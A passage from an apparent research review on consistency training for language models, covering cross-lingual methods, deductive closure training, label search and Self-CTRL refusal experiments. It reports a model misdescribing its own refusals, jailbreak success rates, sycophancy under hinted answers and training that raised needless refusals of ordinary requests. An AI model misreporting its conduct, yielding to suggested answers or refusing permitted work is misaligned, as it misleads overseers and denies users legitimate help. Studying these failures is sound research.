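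$$\pi^\star(y_1\mid x_1)\propto\rho(y_1\mid x_1)\,\rho(y_2\mid x_2)^{\beta_1},\qquad \pi^\star(y_2\mid x_2)\propto\rho(y_2\mid x_2)\,\rho(y_1\mid x_1)^{\beta_2}$$

In each language, an answer's original probability is multiplied by a power of its probability in the other language. If $\beta_1\beta_2=1$, raising the right-hand expression to the power $\beta_1$ gives the left-hand one. All answers then have the same ranking in both languages, which satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon=0$.

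The weights determine which language's probabilities change. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Swahili.

| Weights | Truth in English | Truth in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Even ($\beta_{\text{English}}=\beta_{\text{Swahili}}=1$) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| English anchored ($0.1$ and $10$) | 0.79 | almost 1 |
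| Swahili anchored ($10$ and $0.1$) | 0.06 | 0.43 |

Anchoring on Swahili leads the model to favor the falsehood in both languages, while anchoring on English leads it to favor the truth in both. However, anchoring on English also makes the model far more certain in Swahili than it ever was in English.

Minimising the objective directly would require the model to generate new responses at every step. DCO avoids this by computing the target from the frozen copy and training the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, to match the target's logarithm. Liu, Qi and colleagues prove that both methods have the same best solution. The trainer needs only a list of candidate answers in both languages, not an answer key.

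### What DCO did

Liu, Qi and colleagues first trained five models in 12 languages at once, using exam questions from MMMLU, a translated version of a widely used general-knowledge test. The table gives the change in percentage points. For comparison, it includes CALM, an earlier method that trains the model towards the majority answer across languages.

| Model | RankC before | DCO: RankC, English accuracy, other accuracy | CALM: RankC, English accuracy, other accuracy |
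|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 | +10.6, +4.0, +9.6 | +4.2, 0.0, +4.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 73.6 | +6.5, +0.9, +2.5 | +3.0, −0.4, 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | +2.7, +0.4, +1.3 | +0.3, −2.1, −1.1 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72.2 | +5.3, +0.5, +0.5 | +1.4, −2.2, −2.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.9 | +9.4, +7.5, +7.6 | +3.0, −2.2, −5.0 |

With CALM, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, as happens when a vote spreads wrong answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to near-random votes in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. But they left those two languages out of this experiment, so any bad votes must have come from others, perhaps Hindi, in which Llama got only 35% right.

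DCO did better because it takes confidence into account. On Qwen2.5-14B, the entropy of the answer distribution averaged 0.41 when the model was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. The model therefore tended to be less confident when it was wrong, and a spread-out distribution has little effect when multiplied with others. On Aya, however, consistency rose by five points while accuracy hardly changed.

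The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 high-school microeconomics questions and tested whether the effect spread to other subjects. RankC between English and the other languages rose by 10 to 11 points in anatomy, medical genetics and mathematics. Average accuracy in the other languages rose by 3.8 points in anatomy and 12.4 in college mathematics. Economics questions can't have taught the model anatomy, so training must have improved its use of knowledge it already had.

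Qwen2.5-14B's improvement in Spanish may not have come from gaining knowledge of particular facts. The model scored 56.8% on the exam questions in Spanish before training and 69.8% after DCO on English and Spanish. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.4% before training. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to know less, so the 14B model probably had trouble with the exam format in Spanish. Fixing that problem would raise scores in every subject without connecting separate stores of facts. The other large models gained at most 3 points of average accuracy outside English when trained on one language pair at a time.

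The gains were larger on BMLAMA, a set of unfinished factual sentences with candidate endings. Accuracy in languages other than English rose by 12 to 18 points on the same five models. Pairing Korean with French, without English, also raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy, from 40.6% to 52.5% in Korean and from 36.7% to 53.7% in French. Each language seems to have contributed something that the other lacked.

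Swahili and Yoruba show what happens when one language is much weaker. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Training | English | Other language | RankC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, even weights | −4.8 | +2.3 | 49.4 → 59.2 |
| Swahili, anchored on Swahili | −11.7 | +0.2 | 49.4 → 59.5 |
| Swahili, anchored on English | slight rise | +4.2 | 49.4 → 56.6 |
| Yoruba, even weights | −15.9 | −1.2 | 45.7 → 57.2 |
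| Yoruba, anchored on Yoruba | −20.0 | −1.2 | 45.7 → 55.4 |
| Yoruba, anchored on English | +3.0 | +1.4 | 45.7 → 51.7 |

For both language pairs, the training that produced the least agreement produced the best accuracy, so a developer who looked only at RankC would have chosen the wrong setting each time. With even weights, Yoruba training made the model more consistent but less accurate in both languages. Even anchoring on English was inefficient, since it changed 54% of the Swahili answers to gain four points of accuracy.

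### PolyFact's comparison of four methods

These tests all gave the model a list of possible answers. PolyFact also includes a test without one. It contains 58,807 facts from Wikidata, such as who directed a film or where someone died, each written as a multiple-choice question in 12 languages. While building it, von Rad and colleagues found that a program could score 70% without reading the questions, by choosing the option that was most often correct in other questions. A model using this trick would look very consistent, since the trick works in every language. Redrawing the wrong options reduced the program's score to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

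The researchers trained OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size with more multilingual training, in four ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning taught the correct answer in each language separately.
- DCO matched answer distributions across languages, using Liu, Qi and colleagues' method.
- CM-Align used the model's behaviour in English as the standard for other languages.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers that the model wrote itself.

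For the reinforcement learning, the model answered each question eight times in all 12 languages. Each set of 12 answers earned

$$R=\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} r_\ell+\mathbb{1}[\text{all 12 correct}]$$

where $r_\ell$ is 1 for the correct option in language $\ell$, 0 for another option, and −0.5 for an answer not on the list. The training compares scores across all the languages together, so a fact on which every attempt scores the same has no effect. Both this method and supervised fine-tuning use the answer key, which consistency training does without.

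The free-form columns below come from KLAR, where the model has to write the answer without seeing any options. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | RankC on PolyFact | Consistently right in all 12 languages | Consistently wrong in all 12 | Free-form accuracy, trained languages | Free-form accuracy, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 57.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
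| Supervised | 56.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 25.9 | 13.0 |
| DCO | 63.2 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 30.9 | 17.3 |
| CM-Align | 58.9 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 36.4 | 22.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 33.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen, untrained | 62.4 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Supervised | 65.7 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 50.5 | 39.9 |
| DCO | 68.3 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 47.1 | 35.9 |
| CM-Align | 63.5 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 53.3 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.0 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 57.1 | 44.0 |

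DCO produced the most agreement on both models. On Qwen, none of the added agreement carried over to free-form answers on average, and free-form accuracy fell in some languages, including from 53.3% to 44.6% in Russian and from 24.7% to 14.5% in Korean. On OLMo, DCO improved free-form answers, though less than CM-Align or reinforcement learning did. The added agreement didn't carry over well even to other tests with listed answers. RankC rose by 5.9 points on PolyFact but by only 0.2 points for OLMo and 0.5 for Qwen on BMLAMA.

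This looks more like output smoothing than integration, at least on Qwen. DCO adjusts the relative probabilities of listed answers, and a model can learn to do that without getting better at producing an answer unaided. DCO's effect spread from economics to anatomy, but those exam questions had the same format. The limitation may come from DCO's reliance on lists rather than from the underlying objective. When Liu, Qi and colleagues optimised that objective using the model's own free-form solutions to mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.8% in Chinese and from 89.2% to 90.0% in English. This was a small trial with two models and one pair of languages.

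Reinforcement learning transferred best on Qwen, including to ten languages left out of training. On OLMo, it raised accuracy in 15 of KLAR's 17 languages. The largest gain among the new languages was 12.6 points, in Catalan. Memorising separate answers for each trained language would not explain gains in untrained ones. But most of OLMo's improvement came from fewer incoherent answers, such as random numbers or mixtures of languages. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model connected knowledge across languages. Reinforcement learning also had the advantage of letting the models practise written answers with an answer key, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coupling the languages.

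### Changes inside the PolyFact models

Von Rad and colleagues looked for neurons in OLMo that were active mainly in one language. For each neuron in the MLP layers, they measured how often it was active in each of the 12 languages and calculated the entropy of those frequencies. Low entropy means one language accounts for most of the activity. They took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assigned each to its most active language.

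After reinforcement learning, the number of neurons assigned to English rose from 1,671 to 2,310. It fell from 424 to 271 for Bengali and from 337 to 232 for Swahili. Supervised fine-tuning changed little. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning reduced language specialisation and increased sharing. But the method always selects the same number of neurons, so these counts can't measure a change in overall specialisation. A larger English share could result from neurons for other languages becoming less specialised, or from neurons for English becoming more so.

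Supervised fine-tuning raised the overlap between the attention heads most important for German and for French from 25% to 90%. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Reinforcement learning increased the overlap less. If shared heads were enough to produce consistent answers, supervised fine-tuning should have made OLMo the most consistent, but its RankC fell slightly. All of these measurements are correlational, since the researchers did not alter any neurons or heads to test the effect. The researchers also did not report these measurements for DCO, so the results don't show whether DCO merged anything inside the model.

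### Where agreement breaks down

In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of ___" and replaced only the subject's name with its equivalent in another language. They then compared the model's predictions for the two versions at each layer. Agreement did not rise steadily through the layers. In the larger Llama model, for instance, it recovered from the middle layers onwards and then dropped in the last layer. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

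The researchers tested for a causal effect by copying the activations of selected neurons from the English version into the mixed version. This raised agreement in the larger versions of two model families and the smaller version of a third, but had little effect in the others. The selected neurons therefore affect agreement in some models, but copying a model's English state into another prompt tends to produce its English answer, whether or not that answer is true.

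Ai and colleagues also compared existing models trained in different ways. Code-switched training, which uses text that mixes languages within a sentence, was associated with much better agreement, especially for languages not written in the Latin alphabet. Training to match words with their translations was also associated with much better agreement, but instruction tuning on multilingual data helped little. The models may differ in other ways too, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than training one model with and without mixed text.

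They do fit a result from PolyFact. Before the main training, von Rad and colleagues trained some copies of their models on 235.5 million tokens of translated talks, with the translations placed one after another. RankC on PolyFact rose by 1.3 points for OLMo and fell by 1.2 for Qwen, while free-form accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points. Howe and Wingate's small models likewise learned to translate between codes from paired passages without sharing much else. Mixed sentences may work better because the model has to use a foreign name in the same context as the familiar one, instead of learning two complete passages.

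### Spreading errors and losing local answers

Anchoring on English can replace correct answers in other languages with the model's English mistakes. Suppose a model leans slightly towards a falsehood in English, giving the true answer a probability of 0.4, but gives the true answer 0.9 in Swahili. DCO with even weights would move both probabilities to 0.86. Anchoring on English with the weights used above would reduce the Swahili probability to 0.14.

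Liu, Qi and colleagues' results are weak evidence of this. After the economics training, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in Chinese fell by about 3 points in anatomy and in high-school mathematics, the two test subjects in which it had done better in Chinese than in English. Its Chinese accuracy rose in the three subjects in which it had done better in English. But the falls amount to about four questions out of 135 and nine out of 270, and averages don't show whether the new errors matched the English ones. A direct test would take the questions that a model originally got right in Chinese and wrong in English, and count how many it still got right in Chinese after training.

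PolyFact gives clearer evidence that shared errors increase, but not of where they come from. After DCO, the share of facts that OLMo got consistently wrong in all 12 languages rose from 1.5% to 4.1%, as the table shows. More than a third of OLMo's new agreement across all 12 languages was on wrong answers, compared with about a sixth of Qwen's.

Consistency can also be the wrong goal. Someone who asks in German which number to call for an ambulance probably needs 112, while someone who asks in Japanese probably needs 119. Liu, Qi and colleagues warn that strict training could erase such differences, but their experiments can't measure this loss because the test questions are translations with the same correct answer in every language. Researchers could add questions whose answers should differ by language and check that the model's answers still differ after training.

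Von Rad and colleagues measured a smaller loss of this kind, involving names. Wikidata often lists a person or company under its English name even in other languages, so the reinforcement learning sometimes rewarded the English form. Proper names were the answers to 55% of the questions in KLAR, but to 76% of the French questions and 73% of the Spanish questions that OLMo got right before the training and wrong afterwards.

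## Experiments with implied facts and self-descriptions

A model may answer a question the same way in every wording and language and still fail to use the fact elsewhere. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will also accept that the capital is inland, reject the statement that Canberra is not the capital, and book a flight to Canberra when asked to arrange a visit to the national parliament. To respond this way, a model has to combine the fact with other things it knows, such as where Canberra is, and can't just copy one answer from question to question.

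Suppose a model is certain that Canberra is inland and gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.8. It should give "The capital of Australia is inland" at least 0.8, because that would also be true if some other inland city were the capital. It should give "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" exactly 0.2. A model that gives these three statements probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 contradicts itself twice, even if it gives every paraphrase of a statement the same probability. Failures on this test are harder to interpret than failures on paraphrases, because the model may lack the background fact or be bad at drawing the inference.

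### Deductive closure training

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had a model write out part of this closure and then trained the model on it. They reasoned that models are more reliable at judging how statements relate than at judging whether they are true. A model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may work it out once the prompt gives his birth and death years.

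Deductive closure training (DCT) has five steps.

1. The trainer collects seed statements, either from a trusted source or by asking the model for factual claims.
2. The model writes statements that each seed implies and others that contradict it. In some versions, it then checks each relation and drops the doubtful ones.
3. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true, including the seed.
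4. A program considers every way of labelling the statements true or false, rules out the inconsistent ones, and keeps the most probable of the rest.
5. The trainer fine-tunes the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, the model also learns to answer "False" to the others.

If $r_j$ is a statement and $t_j$ its label, the program in step 4 chooses

$$T^*=\arg\max_{T\ \text{consistent}}\ \prod_j p(t_j\mid r_j)$$

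A labelling is consistent if, whenever the seed is labelled true, its implications are labelled true and its contradictions are labelled false. A seed labelled false places no restriction on the other labels, since false statements can have true consequences.

The table applies this rule to two imaginary models that both lean towards a common mistake.

| Statement | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
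| Sydney is the capital of Australia (seed) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The capital of Australia is on the coast (implied) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia (contradicts the seed) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Score of the best labelling with a true seed | 0.036 | 0.294 |
| Score of the best labelling with a false seed | 0.224 | 0.196 |

Both models rate the false seed as probably true. In Model 1 the mistake is isolated, so the model's other beliefs outweigh it and training corrects it. In Model 2 other false beliefs support the mistake, so training reinforces both the mistake and its false consequence. DCT can therefore correct a divided false belief but is likely to strengthen a well-integrated one.

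Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of DCT can't make a correct answer less likely if two conditions hold. The model's answers to related seed questions must be right at least a share $p^*$ of the time, and seeing a correct seed answer must multiply the chance of a correct answer by at least $1/p^*$ on average. For example, if seed answers are right 80% of the time, a correct one has to raise that chance from 0.4 to at least 0.5. Then, even if wrong seed answers never lead to a right answer, the overall chance is still at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The proof doesn't cover subjects where most of the model's own claims are wrong.

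The experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things, its accuracy rose from 71.7% with an ordinary prompt to 83.5% after DCT on its own claims. Without the consistency step, accuracy was 77.5%. But training only on the seeds that the model rated as probably true gave 80.0%, so about 8 of the 12 points of improvement required no implied statements. It is uncertain how much the implied statements contributed, because these averages have margins of error of three to five points.

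The researchers also tested pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Judging from the accuracy figures, however, the share in which it called both false rose from about 18% to 28%, so the model became more consistent partly by rejecting more claims.

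### Spreading a newly taught fact

When a developer teaches a model that the United Kingdom has a new prime minister, the model should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. Ordinary fine-tuning is bad at updating such related answers. Akyürek and colleagues tested DCT on MQuAKE, a set of deliberately false facts with questions that require combining each one with another fact. The table gives the percentage of these questions the model answered correctly.

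| Method | 10 new facts | 100 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the facts | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT, which edits selected parameters | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo, which looks facts up in an external store | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| DCT with implications | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| DCT with implications and related facts | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

In the last row, the model also listed related background facts and combined them with the new one. This worked best in all three columns, although the results for ten facts have margins of error of several points and most answers were still wrong.

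A correct answer here is weaker evidence of integration than it seems, because DCT includes the consequences in the training data. The model may have learned each consequence as a separate fact. The instructions for generating these consequences also included examples that closely resemble the test questions, such as the capital of Stephen Hawking's imagined home country. Correct answers about consequences that the model never wrote out during training would be better evidence.

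Akyürek and colleagues' work on the reversal curse provides a little of that evidence. They trained the model on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" and asked it who Karen Lawrence's child was. The model answered 2.2% of such questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after DCT. It had written out the reversed version of only 22% of the statements, so DCT seems to have helped with some facts whose reversals were missing from the training data. But when the training statements began with a description and ended with a name, the model reversed 43% of them and still answered only 15.7% of the reversed questions correctly.

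The effect of a false seed depends on how the developer uses DCT. If the seeds are the model's own claims, the consistency step can reject false ones, as it did for Model 1. But if the developer is teaching new facts, DCT treats every seed as true and discards whatever conflicts with it. Given the false statement that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model concluded that he was born in Finland, which doesn't follow even if the statement is true. The researchers judged only about a third of the implications generated for MQuAKE to be strictly logical, though they judged 69 to 78% plausible. One false seed can therefore teach the model several other falsehoods. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to make a model produce consistent misinformation.

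Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place DCT in a general framework for training on relations between answers. Their rule for factual consistency is that a model must judge one of two contradictory statements true and the other false. For example, a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should reject the claim that the Meiji era was part of the feudal period. The rule as written is too strict, because a model should reject both "Sydney is the capital" and "Melbourne is the capital", as DCT allows, even though they contradict each other. Pres and colleagues still list incomplete logical generalisation among the failures that persist in large models.

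### Repairing answers or training on rules

Developers can also remove contradictions without training the model. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) built a system called REFLEX around a frozen 11-billion-parameter model. For each possible answer to a question, the model generates reasons why it might be true, then reasons for those reasons, and labels each statement true or false. To resolve contradictions, a solver then changes the labels that give the smallest total penalty, with a larger penalty for changing a more confident belief. In one example, the model labeled as true both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, with more confidence about spiders. The solver chose giraffes because of the model's surrounding beliefs.

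On three sets of science questions, the share of applicable if–then rules that the beliefs obeyed rose from 86–88% to 96–97%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9%, from 74.0% to 75.0% and from 80.2% to 80.0%. Repairs can introduce errors as well as fix them. In one case, the model correctly doubted that river deltas always provide fresh water, but the solver replaced this belief with a false one because the model strongly believed that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water.

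*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) applies a simpler fix to logic problems whose answers are true, false or unknown. The method compares the model's answers for a statement and its negation, then reconciles them. This improved both models in the study, but according to the paper, answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

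Repairs of this kind leave the model as divided as before. REFLEX builds a new graph for every question, so it can also make incompatible repairs to two related questions. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph across questions or using the repaired beliefs to update the model. The second suggestion is close to what DCT does. Akyürek and colleagues compared repair without training to DCT on CREAK, using the unlabelled test claims to generate related statements. Repair without training scored 77.7%, and the best version of DCT scored 85.5%.

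Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, train a model on facts and logical rules that come from outside it. As *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the method, the loss rewards a high probability that the model's beliefs obey the rules. For a rule "if A, then B", treating the two beliefs as independent gives

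$$P(\text{rule obeyed})=1-p_A(1-p_B)$$

Suppose a model gives A, "an albatross is a bird", a probability of 0.8, and B, "an albatross is an animal", a probability of 0.3. It satisfies the rule "if A, then B" with a probability of 0.44. Training can improve this by raising the probability of B or lowering that of A, and a model that gave A a probability of 0 would satisfy the rule perfectly. Outside facts are needed to make training raise B instead of lowering A. Calanzone and colleagues report that their models became more consistent than earlier ones on a given rule, and that the effects of training extended to similar facts in other datasets.

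Logical rules alone are also not enough when there are no outside facts. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) trains a verifier to judge a model's attempts at a problem from its activations. The verifier must give opposite verdicts on the claims that an attempt is correct and that it is incorrect, and the same verdict on attempts that reach the same answer. As in contrast-consistent search, the rule about opposite claims requires two loss terms.

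### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the label search described earlier, relies less on logic than on how well a pretrained model can predict the labels from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* scores a set of labels $D$ by

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ for claim $x_i$ given all the other claims and their labels. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

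Suppose the claims are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. The only logical constraint is that a claim and its reverse get different labels. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless satisfies this constraint, but so does labelling lying and hacking as more harmless. ICM selects the first labelling because the pretrained model assigns it a higher probability. This illustrates why Qiu and colleagues treat the pretrained model as the source of supervision.

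Trying every possible labelling would take too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label that the model predicts from the other labels, and resolves any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search continues, which helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. In a test on questions about common misconceptions, starting with entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

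The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on labels from three sources.

| Task | ICM | Benchmark | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Rejecting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

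ICM did better at choosing between responses, where the benchmark labels came from individual human annotators. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time. The assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet matched, on average, its counterpart trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

These results show that coherence can be a good way to find correct labels, but not that ICM connects separate pieces of knowledge. When the researchers replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, performance dropped. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the way the model already understands the task. On this view, the training makes an existing concept easier to use.

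ICM therefore fails when the desired concept isn't salient to the model. In one test, the researchers built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, since that rule was unrelated to how the model judged poems. Some tasks also required logical checks. Without them, when ICM labeled which responses were more helpful, it almost always gave every example the same label.

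A model can also find a coherent but unwanted concept, which is harder to notice. Canavan and colleagues tested several methods, including a relative of ICM that needs less computation, on pairs of maths solutions. When they added a character who agreed with one solution at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of verb tense by less than 2. The methods' confidence was also about as high on political value judgements as on mathematics. If a developer used such a method because no correct labels existed, nothing would reveal these failures.

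### Matching self-descriptions to behaviour

A model's description of itself also implies how it will behave. Llama-3.1-8B described itself as not responding to requests that invoke discriminatory stereotypes, but it complied when asked to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers. *Self-CTRL* trains a model on pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about how it handles a type of request and a request of that type. The model answers each prompt without seeing its answer to the other, and a judge or a formula scores how well the description predicts the behaviour.

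Reinforcement learning then raises this score by changing the description, the behaviour or both:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{description}}$$

Training rewards only descriptions when $\lambda=0$ and only behaviour when $\lambda=1$. At each step, the model writes several candidate descriptions, and the judge compares each with the model's most probable behaviour. For behaviour training, the judge compares several behaviours with the most probable description. When the refusal experiment below trained only descriptions or only behaviour, it also penalised changes to the other.

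The coin experiment is useful because a formula can score exactly how well the model's stated probabilities match the flips it writes. The researchers invented 100 named coins, each with its own probability of landing heads, and taught a model to write sequences of flips for all of them. For 50 coins, they also taught it to state the probability. They then used Self-CTRL on 40 of the remaining coins, changing only the stated probabilities, and held out the last 10.

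If a model writes $h$ heads and $t$ tails and states a probability $b$ of heads, the score is

$$h\log b+t\log(1-b)$$

For seven heads and three tails, stating a 0.7 probability of heads scores −6.1, stating 0.5 scores −6.9, and stating 0.3 scores −9.5. The score is highest when the stated probability matches the proportion of heads in the flips, so the reward can be computed without knowing the coin's true bias.

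The $R^2$ between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64 on the held-out coins. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than always stating the average. For the 40 coins used in Self-CTRL, it rose from −0.23 to 0.65. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the true probabilities of 90 coins. It scored 1.00 against the true values of the 40 coins, which it could memorise, but only 0.62 against its own flips on the held-out ones.

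This is some of the best evidence that consistency training can help a model use what it has learned in more contexts. The model could already flip the held-out coins but could not describe them well, much as Jack knew who lived in apartment 23-H only when someone asked about Beatrice. Training on other coins let the model use that information in its descriptions. It scored similarly on trained and held-out coins, which suggests that it learned a general way to report its own tendencies rather than 40 separate numbers. But ten coins are a small sample. The comparison model also did about as well on them, so consistency training is not the only way to give a model this ability.

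### Describing when a model refuses

The refusal experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and 756 training examples. Here the description was a short rule saying what the model would and would not write for a type of request. No formula can decide whether a response follows such a rule, so the model served as a jury, with jurors instructed to follow different ethical theories. The jurors should reach the same verdict if the rule is precise and disagree if it is vague.

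To test the rules, the researchers used Gemini, a Google model, as an outside auditor. Gemini read a rule and wrote requests that the tested model should refuse if the rule was accurate. Before training, the tested model refused 36% of them. After training on descriptions alone, it refused 92% and complied with 99% of the requests that its rules allowed.

A model could do well on this test by promising to refuse only the most extreme requests. A second test guards against that by using 400 borderline requests written without seeing the rules. Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each one, with and without reading its rule, and the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the rule provided:

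$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with rule}-\text{accuracy without rule}}{1-\text{accuracy without rule}}$$

If Gemini is right 60% of the time without the rule and 90% with it, the gain is 0.75. A negative gain means the rule made Gemini less accurate. The table also shows how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, succeeded.

| Training | Gain from reading the rule | Refused when the rule required it (%) | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
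|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36 | 15.0 |
| Description only | 0.81 | 92 | between 3.5 and 15 |
| Both | 0.66 | 91 | 3.5 |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 62 | 0.5 |

Training the model's self-description made the model more predictable, while training its behaviour made it safer. Scores from the model's own jury also rose for hate speech and vulnerable audiences, two types of request left out of training, so the effect extended beyond the trained rules.

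However, behaviour training also raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary, non-toxic requests from 1% to 10%. Part of its benefit may have come from the model judging its own responses, whether or not it had stated a rule. A comparison model whose judge was never given a rule did slightly better than the behaviour-trained model when Gemini wrote the requests.

When training can change both the model's stated rule and its behaviour, the two may also become consistent in a useless way. In early runs, the model often reduced its rule to "be safe" for every type of request, which could fit almost any behaviour. A model that said it refused everything, and did, would also be consistent. The researchers discouraged these outcomes with more structured questions, the varied jury and an extra penalty for needless refusals. The training data must also include both requests the model would refuse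 and requests it would answer. Qwen3-8B refused so little that almost no training example tested what it would refuse, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

### Which side should move

The coin and refusal experiments call for opposite choices about whether to change a model's behaviour or its description of that behaviour. Suppose a model has correctly learned to flip heads 70% of the time but says the probability is 50%. Either change would make the model consistent, but changing the description gives the right number, while changing the behaviour makes the model flip a fair coin and forget what it had learned. In the refusal experiment, Llama's behaviour was worse than its description, because its stated rules were often stricter than its conduct.

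Pres and colleagues call these two uses of consistency self-description and self-alignment. Self-description leaves harmful behaviour in place but gives developers an accurate account of it, which helps them decide what to fix. Self-alignment trains the model to follow its stated rules, so the outcome depends on the quality of those rules. Successful attacks fell from 15% to 0.5% in a model that already said it would refuse such requests. If its stated rules had allowed those requests, the same training would have rewarded it for complying.

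## Measurements inside the model

The experiments so far judged models by what they wrote, and two models can write the same answers for different internal reasons. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can record its activations, overwrite them, and compare them before and after training. Few have done this for consistency training, and most of the evidence comes from two studies that focus on sycophancy and jailbreaks.

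### The residual stream and activation patching

For each token in a prompt, a language model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the list has 2,560 entries. Each layer's attention heads and MLP read the lists and add their results to them. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. Layers pass results to later layers only through these lists, so a hint can change the answer only by changing the residual stream.

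Activation patching tests which of those changes affect the answer. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the wrapped prompt and overwrites some activations with the saved ones. If the model now gives its clean answer instead of the hinted one, the overwritten activations carried the hint's effect.

To measure how far apart two sets of activations are, researchers often use the L2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to long lists:

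$$\|a-b\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Large activations dominate this measure. A 1% change in an activation of 300 adds 9 to the squared distance, while doubling an activation of 1 adds only 1. Africa and Mani found that activations could reach 100 to 300 or more, and multiplied their version of the ACT loss by 0.0001 to keep the numbers manageable.

### How ACT works

Irpan and colleagues tried patching before they trained anything. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice exam questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Patching in clean activations at layer 20 alone raised this to 65%, and patching them in at every layer raised it to 86%.

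The remaining 14% may be mostly ordinary mistakes. Gemma 2 2B got 61% of the questions right without a hint. If its errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, about 13% of its answers would match the suggested option by chance. On that assumption, patching every layer removed nearly all of the hint's effect.

How much this proves depends on which tokens the researchers patched. The paper's text describes patching every position in the prompt, which would be nearly the same as giving the model the clean prompt. But an illustration in the paper shows patches only on the final tokens that both prompts share, and Irpan, Turner and colleagues describe the patching that way in a post about the work. Patching only the shared tokens would be a stronger test, because the hint's activations would remain and could still influence the response.

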